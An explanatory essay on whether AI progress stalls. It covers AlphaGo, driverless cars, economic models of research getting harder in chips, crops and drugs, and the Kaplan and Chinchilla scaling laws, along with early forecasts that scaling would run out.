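Just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage tried in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* to separate the program's new ideas from the effort behind them. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. The team had 15 to 20 people, while most rivals had one or two. The added hardware was enough to lift AlphaGo from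 amateur to professional strength, but only because its method could use that hardware.

Forecasts for Go had varied widely. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought a computer might beat a top player without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. Google DeepMind still claims in *AlphaGo* that the program won "a decade before experts thought possible".

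Brundage shows that this is only partly true. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said Go would take at most five years. At about the same time, a gathering of game-AI specialists generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted four years, which was one year off. But he made that forecast before the second plateau, and Brundage thinks that extending the trend again a year before AlphaGo's win would probably have given a later, less accurate date.

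### What successive S-curves can and cannot tell

More effort had stopped producing much progress in speech and Go because the methods could not use it. New methods could, and by then far more effort was available. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image recogniser, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. These cases support the effort argument only in part. Effort determined how far and how fast the new methods went, but extra computing power did little to end the plateaus while the old methods were still in use.

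Several S-curves in a row can add up to fairly steady progress. Suppose each method eventually adds 10 points to some score, with about 85% of the gain coming in the five years around the midpoint of its rise. (By year *t* it has added 10/(1 + e^(m − t)) points, where *m* is the midpoint.) If a new method reaches its midpoint every five years, the score rises by 1.4 to 2.6 points a year. If one does so every ten years, the pace swings between 2.5 and 0.13 points a year, and the slow periods would look like a stall.

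Real trends can be as smooth as the five-year case. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI, found no jump worth more than ten years of normal progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no such jump even with AlexNet, which started the rush to neural networks in image recognition, although the group had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

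During a lull, adding up past S-curves cannot show when the next one will start, or whether there will be one. In the ten-year case, half of the 0.13 points a year comes from the last gains of the old method and half from the first gains of the new one. Without the new method, the score would still rise by 0.07 points a year, and no real benchmark is precise enough to tell 0.07 from 0.13. The research itself gave better clues. Seide's group had its result in 2011, when the best speech systems were still close to the plateau, and Go programmers were trying neural networks about a year before AlphaGo beat a professional. Even these clues came only a few years ahead.

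### Driverless cars

For a time, driverless cars looked like another problem that had given way. In DARPA's 2004 desert race, no vehicle got further than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

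None of this happened on time. Google's project, renamed Waymo, reported to California how often its test drivers had to take over from the software. The average distance between takeovers was about 5,100 miles in 2016, 5,600 in 2017, 11,000 in 2018, 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. Companies decided for themselves which takeovers to report and which roads to drive on, so the figures are crude, but they show uneven progress rather than a stall. Meanwhile much of the industry gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

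The main difficulty with driverless cars is that they must fail so rarely. A speech system with a 5% error rate is useful, but American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. A driverless car exactly that safe would have an e^(−N/100) chance of covering *N* million miles without a fatal crash, which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than American drivers, a company would need to drive about that many miles without a fatal crash. Google's cars drove roughly a million miles on public roads in 2016, so at that rate it would have taken three centuries. Companies can also learn from smaller crashes and simulation, but the calculation explains why an impressive demonstration was such weak evidence of when a service would be ready.

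Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Early in 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu ran similar services in Chinese cities. Driverless taxis arrived some five to ten years later than forecast and one city at a time, and most places still don't have them. The technology had not stalled in 2020, even though heavy investment had failed to deliver it by the promised dates.

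### Which plateaus people remember

Speech recognition, protein structure prediction and Go are famous in AI because breakthroughs ended their plateaus. A list of such breakthroughs leaves out the problems that are still stuck, so nobody can use it to estimate how often a plateau ends.

AI Impacts studied sudden jumps more systematically. It took 38 technology trends, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly rose by 200, that counted as a jump of 100 years of progress. It found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the trends, and at least one of more than a century in 15. But the group had picked trends that it expected to contain jumps, and it treats these figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior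 for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, looked at a broader sample of 50 technologies and classed 12 as having made a big jump.

Neither count settles the question about plateaus, because a trend can jump without having been flat first, and flat trends that never jump matter too. A fair list would start from problems that people considered important at some past date, whatever happened to them later. It would use one measure for each problem throughout, define "flat" in advance, and record the effort going into each problem, because we can learn little from an abandoned problem about one that thousands of people are working on. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for AI.

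The speech surveys began in 1997 with twelve predictions, and later surveys included all of them. In 1997 the median respondent expected five of the twelve to come true by 2007. The 2021 survey had only 21 respondents, who dated two of those five to 2021 or earlier: dictation software on most new PCs, and telephone systems that accept speech. They expected voice recognition to be common in homes by 2022. They also expected that by 2030 people would normally book flights by voice, and voice control would be as common in cars as power windows. Over the same period, the lowest error rate on Switchboard fell by almost nine-tenths.

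## 1995 to 2020: economists measure how research gets harder

Economists have measured how rising difficulty and rising effort balance out over decades in chips, farming, medicine and whole economies. Their measurements are a better guide to what usually happens than AI's plateaus, which are few and selectively remembered. This work began as a correction to a theory of economic growth. In 1990 the American economist Paul Romer published a model in which companies pay researchers to look for ideas, and every idea helps people find later ones. In this model a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at, say, 2% a year forever, and doubling their number would raise growth to 4%.

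In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Charles Jones showed that US growth rates had undergone no large, lasting change even though the number of American researchers had multiplied. This did not fit Romer's model. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones therefore kept Romer's idea that researchers drive growth but changed how their results depend on existing knowledge.

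### How the Jones model works

In the model, the new technology that a field gains in a year depends on how much effort goes into research and on how far the field has already come:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *L* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation and applies the model to AI. Jones originally used a single symbol for 1−β.

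The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they produce only about 68% more.

The exponent β (beta) covers the effect of past discoveries, which can go either way. Better microscopes and computers make new discoveries easier, but researchers also tend to pick the easiest discoveries first. To see the net effect, divide both sides by *A*, which turns ideas per year into a percentage rate of growth:

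growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

If effort stays flat and β is above zero, the bottom of the fraction keeps rising and growth fades. If β is zero, growth stays constant, as Romer had assumed. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier and growth accelerates.

The long-run growth rate follows in three steps:

1. Growth is steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction rise at the same percentage rate.
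2. The top rises at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology.
3. Setting these equal gives: long-run growth = λ × growth of effort ÷ β.

If λ is 1, β is 2 and effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 2% a year. Halving the growth rate of effort eventually halves the growth rate of technology. If effort doubles once and then stays flat, technology grows faster at first, but its growth then fades, because steady growth depends on the growth rate of effort, not its size. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, or *r*, the growth in technology that each 1% growth in effort can sustain. Economists have since tried to estimate *r* for AI research too.

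Jones's model limits the effort argument, because the share of people who do research can rise for a long time but cannot exceed 100%. In the very long run, the model's growth rate therefore depends on population growth. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a review of this work, concludes that US growth ran well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because people got more education and more of them went into research. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, so growth could slow markedly. Romer came to accept Jones's main point. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, quote a 2018 interview in which he agreed that the model needs some form of diminishing returns.

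### Measuring research in chips, crops, medicine and companies

Other economists defended the idea that researchers stay equally productive. They argued that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers *per product* might not be rising. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual products and companies.

To compare research effort across fields and decades, the economists divided research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, so if a budget and salaries both double, measured effort stays the same. The method also partly accounts for differences in talent, provided that less able researchers earn less.

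The economists measured progress differently in each field. For chips, they used the number of transistors on a processor. Under Moore's law, this number has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35% a year. They counted the research effort of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, they used yield per acre, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For companies, they used growth in sales, staff or market value.

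The table gives estimates from the 2017 version of the study. The crop figures count only research on better seeds. The last column, calculated from β on the assumption that λ is 1, gives the factor by which the number of researchers has to grow each time the technology doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | More researchers per doubling |
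|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of listed US companies | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 6 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | about 5% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 6.3 | 80 times |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 6.8 | 110 times |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 150 times |

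Research productivity fell almost everywhere, halving about every 13 years in the economy as a whole. But Bloom and colleagues found that cotton research became slightly more productive over the forty years when they included research on pesticides and herbicides. Research also became more productive at a minority of companies, between 12% and 22% depending on the sample.

Medicine does not appear in the table because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage. For medicine, the team compared the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so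 research in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β. This is because β measures the added difficulty per unit of progress, and chips made enormous progress. Each doubling of density needed only about 15% more researchers than the last, but there were more than twenty doublings. Companies kept paying for them because better chips were useful almost everywhere.

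### Chips with and without more researchers

The Jones model gives a rough estimate of what would have happened to chip density if the industry had not multiplied its researchers by 18.

Assume that λ is 1, β is 0.2 and growth starts at 35% a year. With flat effort, A^β goes up by the same amount every year, and the growth rate falls in proportion as A^β rises. After *t* years, growth is:

starting growth ÷ (1 + β × starting growth × t)

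For the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, this is 0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43), or about 9% a year. The same model gives the other rows of this table.

| Research effort over 43 years | Growth at the end | Time to double density by then | Total gain in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 9% a year | 8 years | about 1,000 times |
| Rises 4.2 times | 19% a year | 3.6 years | about 28,000 times |
| Rises 18 times (as it did) | 34% a year | 2.1 years | about 2.3 million times |

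Without more effort, rising difficulty would have slowed progress severely, though chips would still have improved a thousandfold. The added effort kept Moore's law going. As the first row shows, flat effort would have made progress about four times slower, because an industry that finds fewer ideas also uses up fewer of the easy ones. The 18-fold figure is often misread to mean that progress would have been 18 times slower.

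The result depends somewhat on λ. With a λ of 0.75, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, so β is closer to 0.15. If effort had stayed flat, growth would then have ended at about 11%.

The effect of flat effort depends much more on the field. Under the same model, it can slow growth in one field and nearly stop it in another. Corn yields grew about 1.4% a year, with a β of 7.2. If effort had stayed flat for 43 years, their growth would have dropped to about 0.3% a year. Most people would call that a stall, since yields would then take more than two centuries to double.

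The formula also assumes that more effort always produces more progress, without limit, and that β never changes. But a real technology can reach a physical limit, and Cunningham and colleagues caution that such exponents need not stay constant. Even if the formula fits forty years of chip data well, the next ten years may not follow the same curve.

### Did they measure the right things?

The most basic objection concerns the meaning of an "idea". Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues show that, for computer chips, this choice determines whether research productivity rose or fell. In 2014, the industry added more than a million times as many transistors to a chip as it did in 1971. The same data imply that researchers became about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed *number* of transistors,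 but 18 times less productive if each idea adds a fixed *percentage*.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the study measures progress inconsistently. It uses percentages for crops, although yields rose by a roughly constant number of bushels a year, and it uses years of life for medicine because life expectancy rises in a straight line.

In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and they add that if a growing number of researchers produces only linear progress, percentage growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. Their reply seems right for forecasting, because predicting whether the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling requires knowing how much effort each doubling takes, however ideas are defined. But Guzey and colleagues are right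 that the title suggests a broader claim. The study gives little reason to think that people are running out of ideas in the everyday sense.

A second objection is that 18 might be the wrong number. Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions could remove it:

1. Leaving out the companies' research on things other than semiconductors brings 18 down to 8, a correction that Bloom and colleagues also tried.
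2. If half of the remaining research went into solar cells, sensors and other devices, 8 becomes 4.
3. If the most gifted engineers left for software, and the average researcher therefore produced a quarter as many ideas, 4 becomes 1.
4. If ageing companies also made their researchers half as effective, chip ideas became easier to find.

Guzey and colleagues do not believe this result and call it extremely unlikely that the effort per doubling stayed constant. In their third step, they challenge the use of salaries to measure talent. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a degree earned about $20,500.

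Bloom and colleagues argue that measurement errors would have to be extraordinary to change the conclusion. If chip researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, the 18-fold increase in their number would have produced growth of 630% a year, with density doubling about every six weeks. In Bloom and colleagues' alternative counts, chip research increased 8-fold to 26-fold. These counts give a β between about 0.14 and 0.22, so the uncertainty changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

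Nintil, a blog on science and technology, recalculated the spending company by company and found that Intel dominated the industry's total. From 1996 to 2015 Intel's research spending rose 6.7 times while its rival AMD's rose 2.4 times, yet AMD later improved the speed of its processors much more than Intel did. That suggested that Intel might have become worse at research while the problem had not become much harder. So the blog left out chip designers and counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply equipment. Their effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether corrected for salaries or for inflation. Counting a single fast-growing manufacturer probably overstates the rise for the whole industry, but the result makes it unlikely that Intel alone explains the rise.

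Nintil drew a different lesson from the result, that steady progress from exponentially growing effort may be how research normally works, with no special crisis in the 1970s or later. Research effort has grown exponentially for as long as anyone has measured it, and so have populations and economies. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* made a similar case for technology in general, and *Draft for comment*, another essay on the Progress Forum, argues that readers outside academic economics have misunderstood the study.

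The figures for the whole economy are the weakest part of the evidence. They rely on *total factor productivity*, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, even though transistors per chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. The measure therefore reflects much besides technology, and so does the β of 3.4 for the economy, which is calculated from it.

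Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two. They matched American patents to nearly all private-sector US companies with employees, and asked whether research still produces patents and whether patents still go with growth. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, but fell among companies listed on stock exchanges, the kind that many earlier studies had used. A 1% increase in a company's research spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. The link between a company's patents and its growth did not weaken, but companies' growth after allowing for their patents declined.

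If this is right, the economy's β also reflects other changes, perhaps in regulation, competition, or how much companies gain from each other's discoveries. Fort and colleagues note that anyone can make the Jones model match the data perfectly by choosing a new β for each field and period. Their own measure has limits too, because companies keep some inventions secret and a patent may represent a smaller advance than it once did. To check whether patents had come to represent smaller advances, they looked at citations and a measure of breakthrough patents, and both also rose per dollar. But their results concern companies in general and do not overturn the chip figures, which are based on transistor counts.

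### Did science become less disruptive?

Another dispute concerns the kind of discoveries that researchers make. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* that science and technology had become much less likely to break with the past. They scored the disruptiveness of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1.

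The score depends on what later papers cite. If they cite a paper but ignore the older work in its reference list, the paper seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both, it seems to have built on it. Suppose ten later papers are relevant: six cite only the paper, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only the references. The score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. They thought the score fell because researchers were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023), a work on digital psychiatry, repeats this explanation and lists other signs of declining creativity.

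Vincent Holst and four colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the databases listed no references for many papers, most of which did have references in the original documents. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database shows no earlier work that later papers could also cite. Missing references were more common among older papers, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. A plotting error had also left these papers out of the charts that would have revealed the problem.

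Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remained after they left these entries out. Even so, the dramatic size of the original result has not held up well. Modern papers also have longer reference lists, which gives later authors more old work to cite and pulls the score towards zero even if science is no less original. The dispute adds little to either side of the argument about AI. Transistor counts and crop yields are better evidence because they measure results rather than citation habits.

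### Drug discovery

Drug discovery is the hardest case for the view that more effort brings faster progress. Companies raised their spending for decades, and scientists gained tools such as DNA sequencing and machines that automatically test huge numbers of chemicals. Even so, the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year showed very little trend from 1970 until the last years of the data.

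Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort in the American drug industry rose about ninefold, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors had calculated that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

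Drug research never stopped producing drugs, but it took ever more effort to keep the number of approvals about level. The new methods did not bring a surge like the one neural networks brought to speech recognition.

Scannell and colleagues also gave reasons beyond biology for why drug research has become harder. A new drug has to improve on every earlier one, including good drugs that became very cheap after their patents expired. Regulators also tend to ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules. Neither problem affects computer chips as much, since a new chip mostly has to beat the previous generation. Some of the measured difficulty of drug research therefore comes from a rising standard for success, and software that has to meet strict safety requirements could face something similar.

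Research productivity partly recovered, from an eleventh of its 1970 level in 2007 to about a fifth by 2014, and approvals were unusually high in 2014 and 2015. A simple count of drugs is a flawed measure, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, because a cure for a common disease and a slightly different painkiller both count as one.

The Jones model leaves out another danger, that poor results can reduce effort. It takes the growth of effort as given, but companies decide each year whether research is worth the money. Trials of brain drugs did especially badly, and *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* reports that AstraZeneca, Bristol-Myers, GSK, Pfizer and Amgen all cut back their neuroscience research. Chip companies' research productivity also fell, but their customers kept buying.

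## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws and the first forecasts that they would run out

Economists have to estimate the returns to research from decades of records, but AI researchers can measure some of them by experiment, because they can train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of data and compute. Three groups did this on a large scale between 2017 and 2022. Their results were very regular, and in all three, each further improvement took far more data or compute than the last. Some people took the curves as a reason to build much larger models, while others took them as a sign that progress would soon become too expensive.

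### Training data in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how much neural networks gain from more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each field, they divided the training data into sets, each about twice the size of the last. They searched for the best model size for each set and scored every model on the same separate examples. The work used about 50 years of GPU time.

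In all four fields the results fitted a *power law*:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here *m* is the amount of training data, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same percentage, but needs twice as much extra data as the one before. The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted exponents.

| Task | Exponent b | Fall in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
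|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 4% | 39,000 times |

Language modelling, the task on which the industry later spent the most, had the worst returns.

Better designs lowered the error at every amount of data but left the exponent almost unchanged. For example, two quite different networks for predicting words had nearly identical exponents. Because the curve is so shallow, even a modest improvement in method lowers the error as much as a lot of extra data would. A different training algorithm lowered the character model's error by about 5%, and matching that with data alone would have taken about 1.7 times as much text.

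Hestness and colleagues expected the power law to end at some point, because mislabelled examples alone would keep the measured error above zero. They had not reached that limit in any of their real tasks.

### Kaplan and the million-fold figure

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mostly at OpenAI, studied language models in much more detail in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They varied the number of *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts) from 768 to 1.5 billion, and the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the networks mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

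Scale mattered a great deal. Loss fell as a power of each input as long as the other inputs were plentiful. The exponent was 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of text and 0.050 for compute. The last of these gives the most quoted piece of arithmetic about language models:

1. If compute grows by a factor *k*, the loss shrinks by a factor k^0.05.
2. For the loss to halve, k^0.05 has to equal 2.
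3. So *k* is 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million.

Doubling compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted the "diminishing returns with increasing scale" and wrote that the trend must eventually level off.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also estimated where its formulas would start to contradict each other. Its recipe was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and very little on more text, so a large enough model would run short of text to learn from. The paper put this point at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, though each figure could be ten times too high or too low, and described it as still many orders of magnitude away. Within about two years, DeepMind had trained Gopher with roughly 6 × 10^23 operations. If the recipe had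 been the only possible one, the first scaling law would have been close to its end by 2022.

### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues recommended the wrong split of extra compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows why this advice looks odd, because Kaplan's own exponents have loss falling faster with more text than with more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues preferred size because larger models learned more from each token. Developers followed their advice, and by early 2022 most of the largest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, however many parameters they had.

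*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked the recipe for dividing compute between parameters and text. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best mix in three ways: by following models of fixed size through training, by fixing the compute and varying the model size, and by fitting a formula to all the results. All three methods suggested that parameters and text should grow about equally, so a model trained with ten times the compute should have roughly 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

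Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the *learning rate*, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the model can settle. Kaplan's group planned the same long schedule for every model and used losses from partway through to estimate how a shorter run would do. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses looked worse than those of a run planned to be short. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than training data. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

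DeepMind tested the new recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25%, and human experts average about 90%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
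|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

The fitted formula explains why the smaller model did better:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. For Gopher, the formula gives 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text, so five-sixths of its avoidable loss came from too little text. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.03, and its additional text lowered it by 0.09. By the same formula,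 the best mix of model size and text could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute.

Chinchilla's loss on this formula is about 1.94. Half of that is 0.97, which is below the floor of 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve the loss. Developers can reduce only the part above the floor, and halving that part takes about 90 times the compute if they increase model size and text in the best proportion. Returns still diminish steeply, but a 90-fold increase is far smaller than the million-fold increase calculated without a floor.

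These fitted numbers are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and disputed the confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues had given one exponent a range of only 0.454 to 0.455, although their three methods had produced estimates from 0.46 to 0.50. The floor also depends on the text and on how developers split it into tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between ranges, not as a theorem. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature in their results, and they had only two comparable runs at large scale.

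Chinchilla moved the expected limit on scaling from model size to data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as were used for Chinchilla. They also suspected that more text would help only if its quality was high.

### Why progress was fast anyway

Progress was fast despite the shallow curve largely because compute grew so quickly. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that the computing power of the leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. With Kaplan's exponent, that growth lowers the loss by 11% a year, which would halve it in six years if the law held that long. Stanford HAI estimates that compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the loss would fall by about 6% a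 year and take almost twelve years to halve.

Thompson and colleagues showed that most of the growth in training compute had come from using more machines for longer. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five or six days in 2012, while the image recogniser NoisyStudent trained on about a thousand specialised processors for six days in 2019. Moving neural networks from ordinary processors to graphics processors had made them about 35 times faster by 2012, but that gain was available only once, and routine improvements in chips were slowing. So the cost of training rose nearly as fast as the compute.

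Thompson and colleagues also accounted for the passage of time in their analysis of image recognition, and found that three years of better methods improved results about as much as ten times the compute.

Small reductions in loss also mattered more than their size suggested. By DeepMind's formula, Chinchilla's total loss was only 3% lower than Gopher's, but the part above the floor was 19% lower. Chinchilla also scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. (DeepMind had changed a few other details of training, so the balance between model size and training text may not account for the whole gain.) Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They compared loss to the total output of an economy, which grows smoothly and doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind the growth.

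Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay for the second anniversary of GPT-3, recalls that many people scoffed at the model's paper in May 2020. OpenAI had built a model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor for moderately better test scores, and critics, who could not yet use it, thought the money was wasted. Half a year later, samples of GPT-3's writing had impressed many people.

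### Forecasts that scaling would run out

Thompson and colleagues made the most quantitative forecast of a slowdown. They collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks and compared each system's accuracy with the compute it used. On ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 2^9, or 512, times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9. In theory, a fourth power might be enough, and halving the error rate would then take only 16 times as much compute, so they saw plenty of room for more efficient methods.

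They then extended the trends and estimated that reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. Reaching 1% would cost about $10^20, roughly a million times what the world economy produces in a year. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and thought the cost would force people towards much more efficient methods or a different kind of machine learning.

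The projections depend heavily on which curve one extends. An exponent of 9 implies that a 5% error rate would take about 1,800 times the compute, not 100,000. The 100,000 figure matches a second estimate, based on the hardware that researchers reported, which found an exponent of about 14. An exponential curve fitted the past results about equally well but put the cost of a 5% error rate at $10^19, 100 million times the power-law projection.

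Kaplan's law for language is even steeper than the ImageNet trend, because compute rises with the 20th power of the improvement in loss. Yet Kaplan and colleagues, also writing in 2020, expected larger models to keep performing better. Both groups agreed that returns diminish, but Thompson and colleagues asked what it would cost to reach a very low error rate, while Kaplan and colleagues asked whether the next tenfold increase in compute would still help.

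The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the link between loss and intelligence in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay of 10 March 2022. He had four main points:

- Scaling laws are observations and not laws of nature like gravity. Moore's law held for decades and then arguably began to slow.
- The laws concern predicting words, which is not the same as understanding them. Asked to continue a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 had the person drink it and die.
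- Recent studies of models even larger than GPT-3 suggested that scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. The field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns."
- Better AI would need to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older programs. In a 2021 contest on the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on rules had beaten the best neural network by a score of 3 to 1.

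The first two points are correct, and DeepMind soon demonstrated the first by replacing Kaplan's recipe. But neither shows that the limit was near. Marcus offered the third point as evidence that it was, and hedged it with "perhaps".

Also in 2022, a pseudonymous first-year PhD student, phdead, posted *We have achieved Noob Gains in AI* on the forum LessWrong. "Noob gains" is weightlifters' slang for the quick progress that beginners make before it gets harder. phdead argued that AI research was already slowing and that the spectacular results of the previous three years came from applying the same few advances to new problems with much more compute. Those advances, all from 2018 or earlier, were the Transformer, training methods that let a model learn from raw data without human labels, and a way of splitting one model across many chips.

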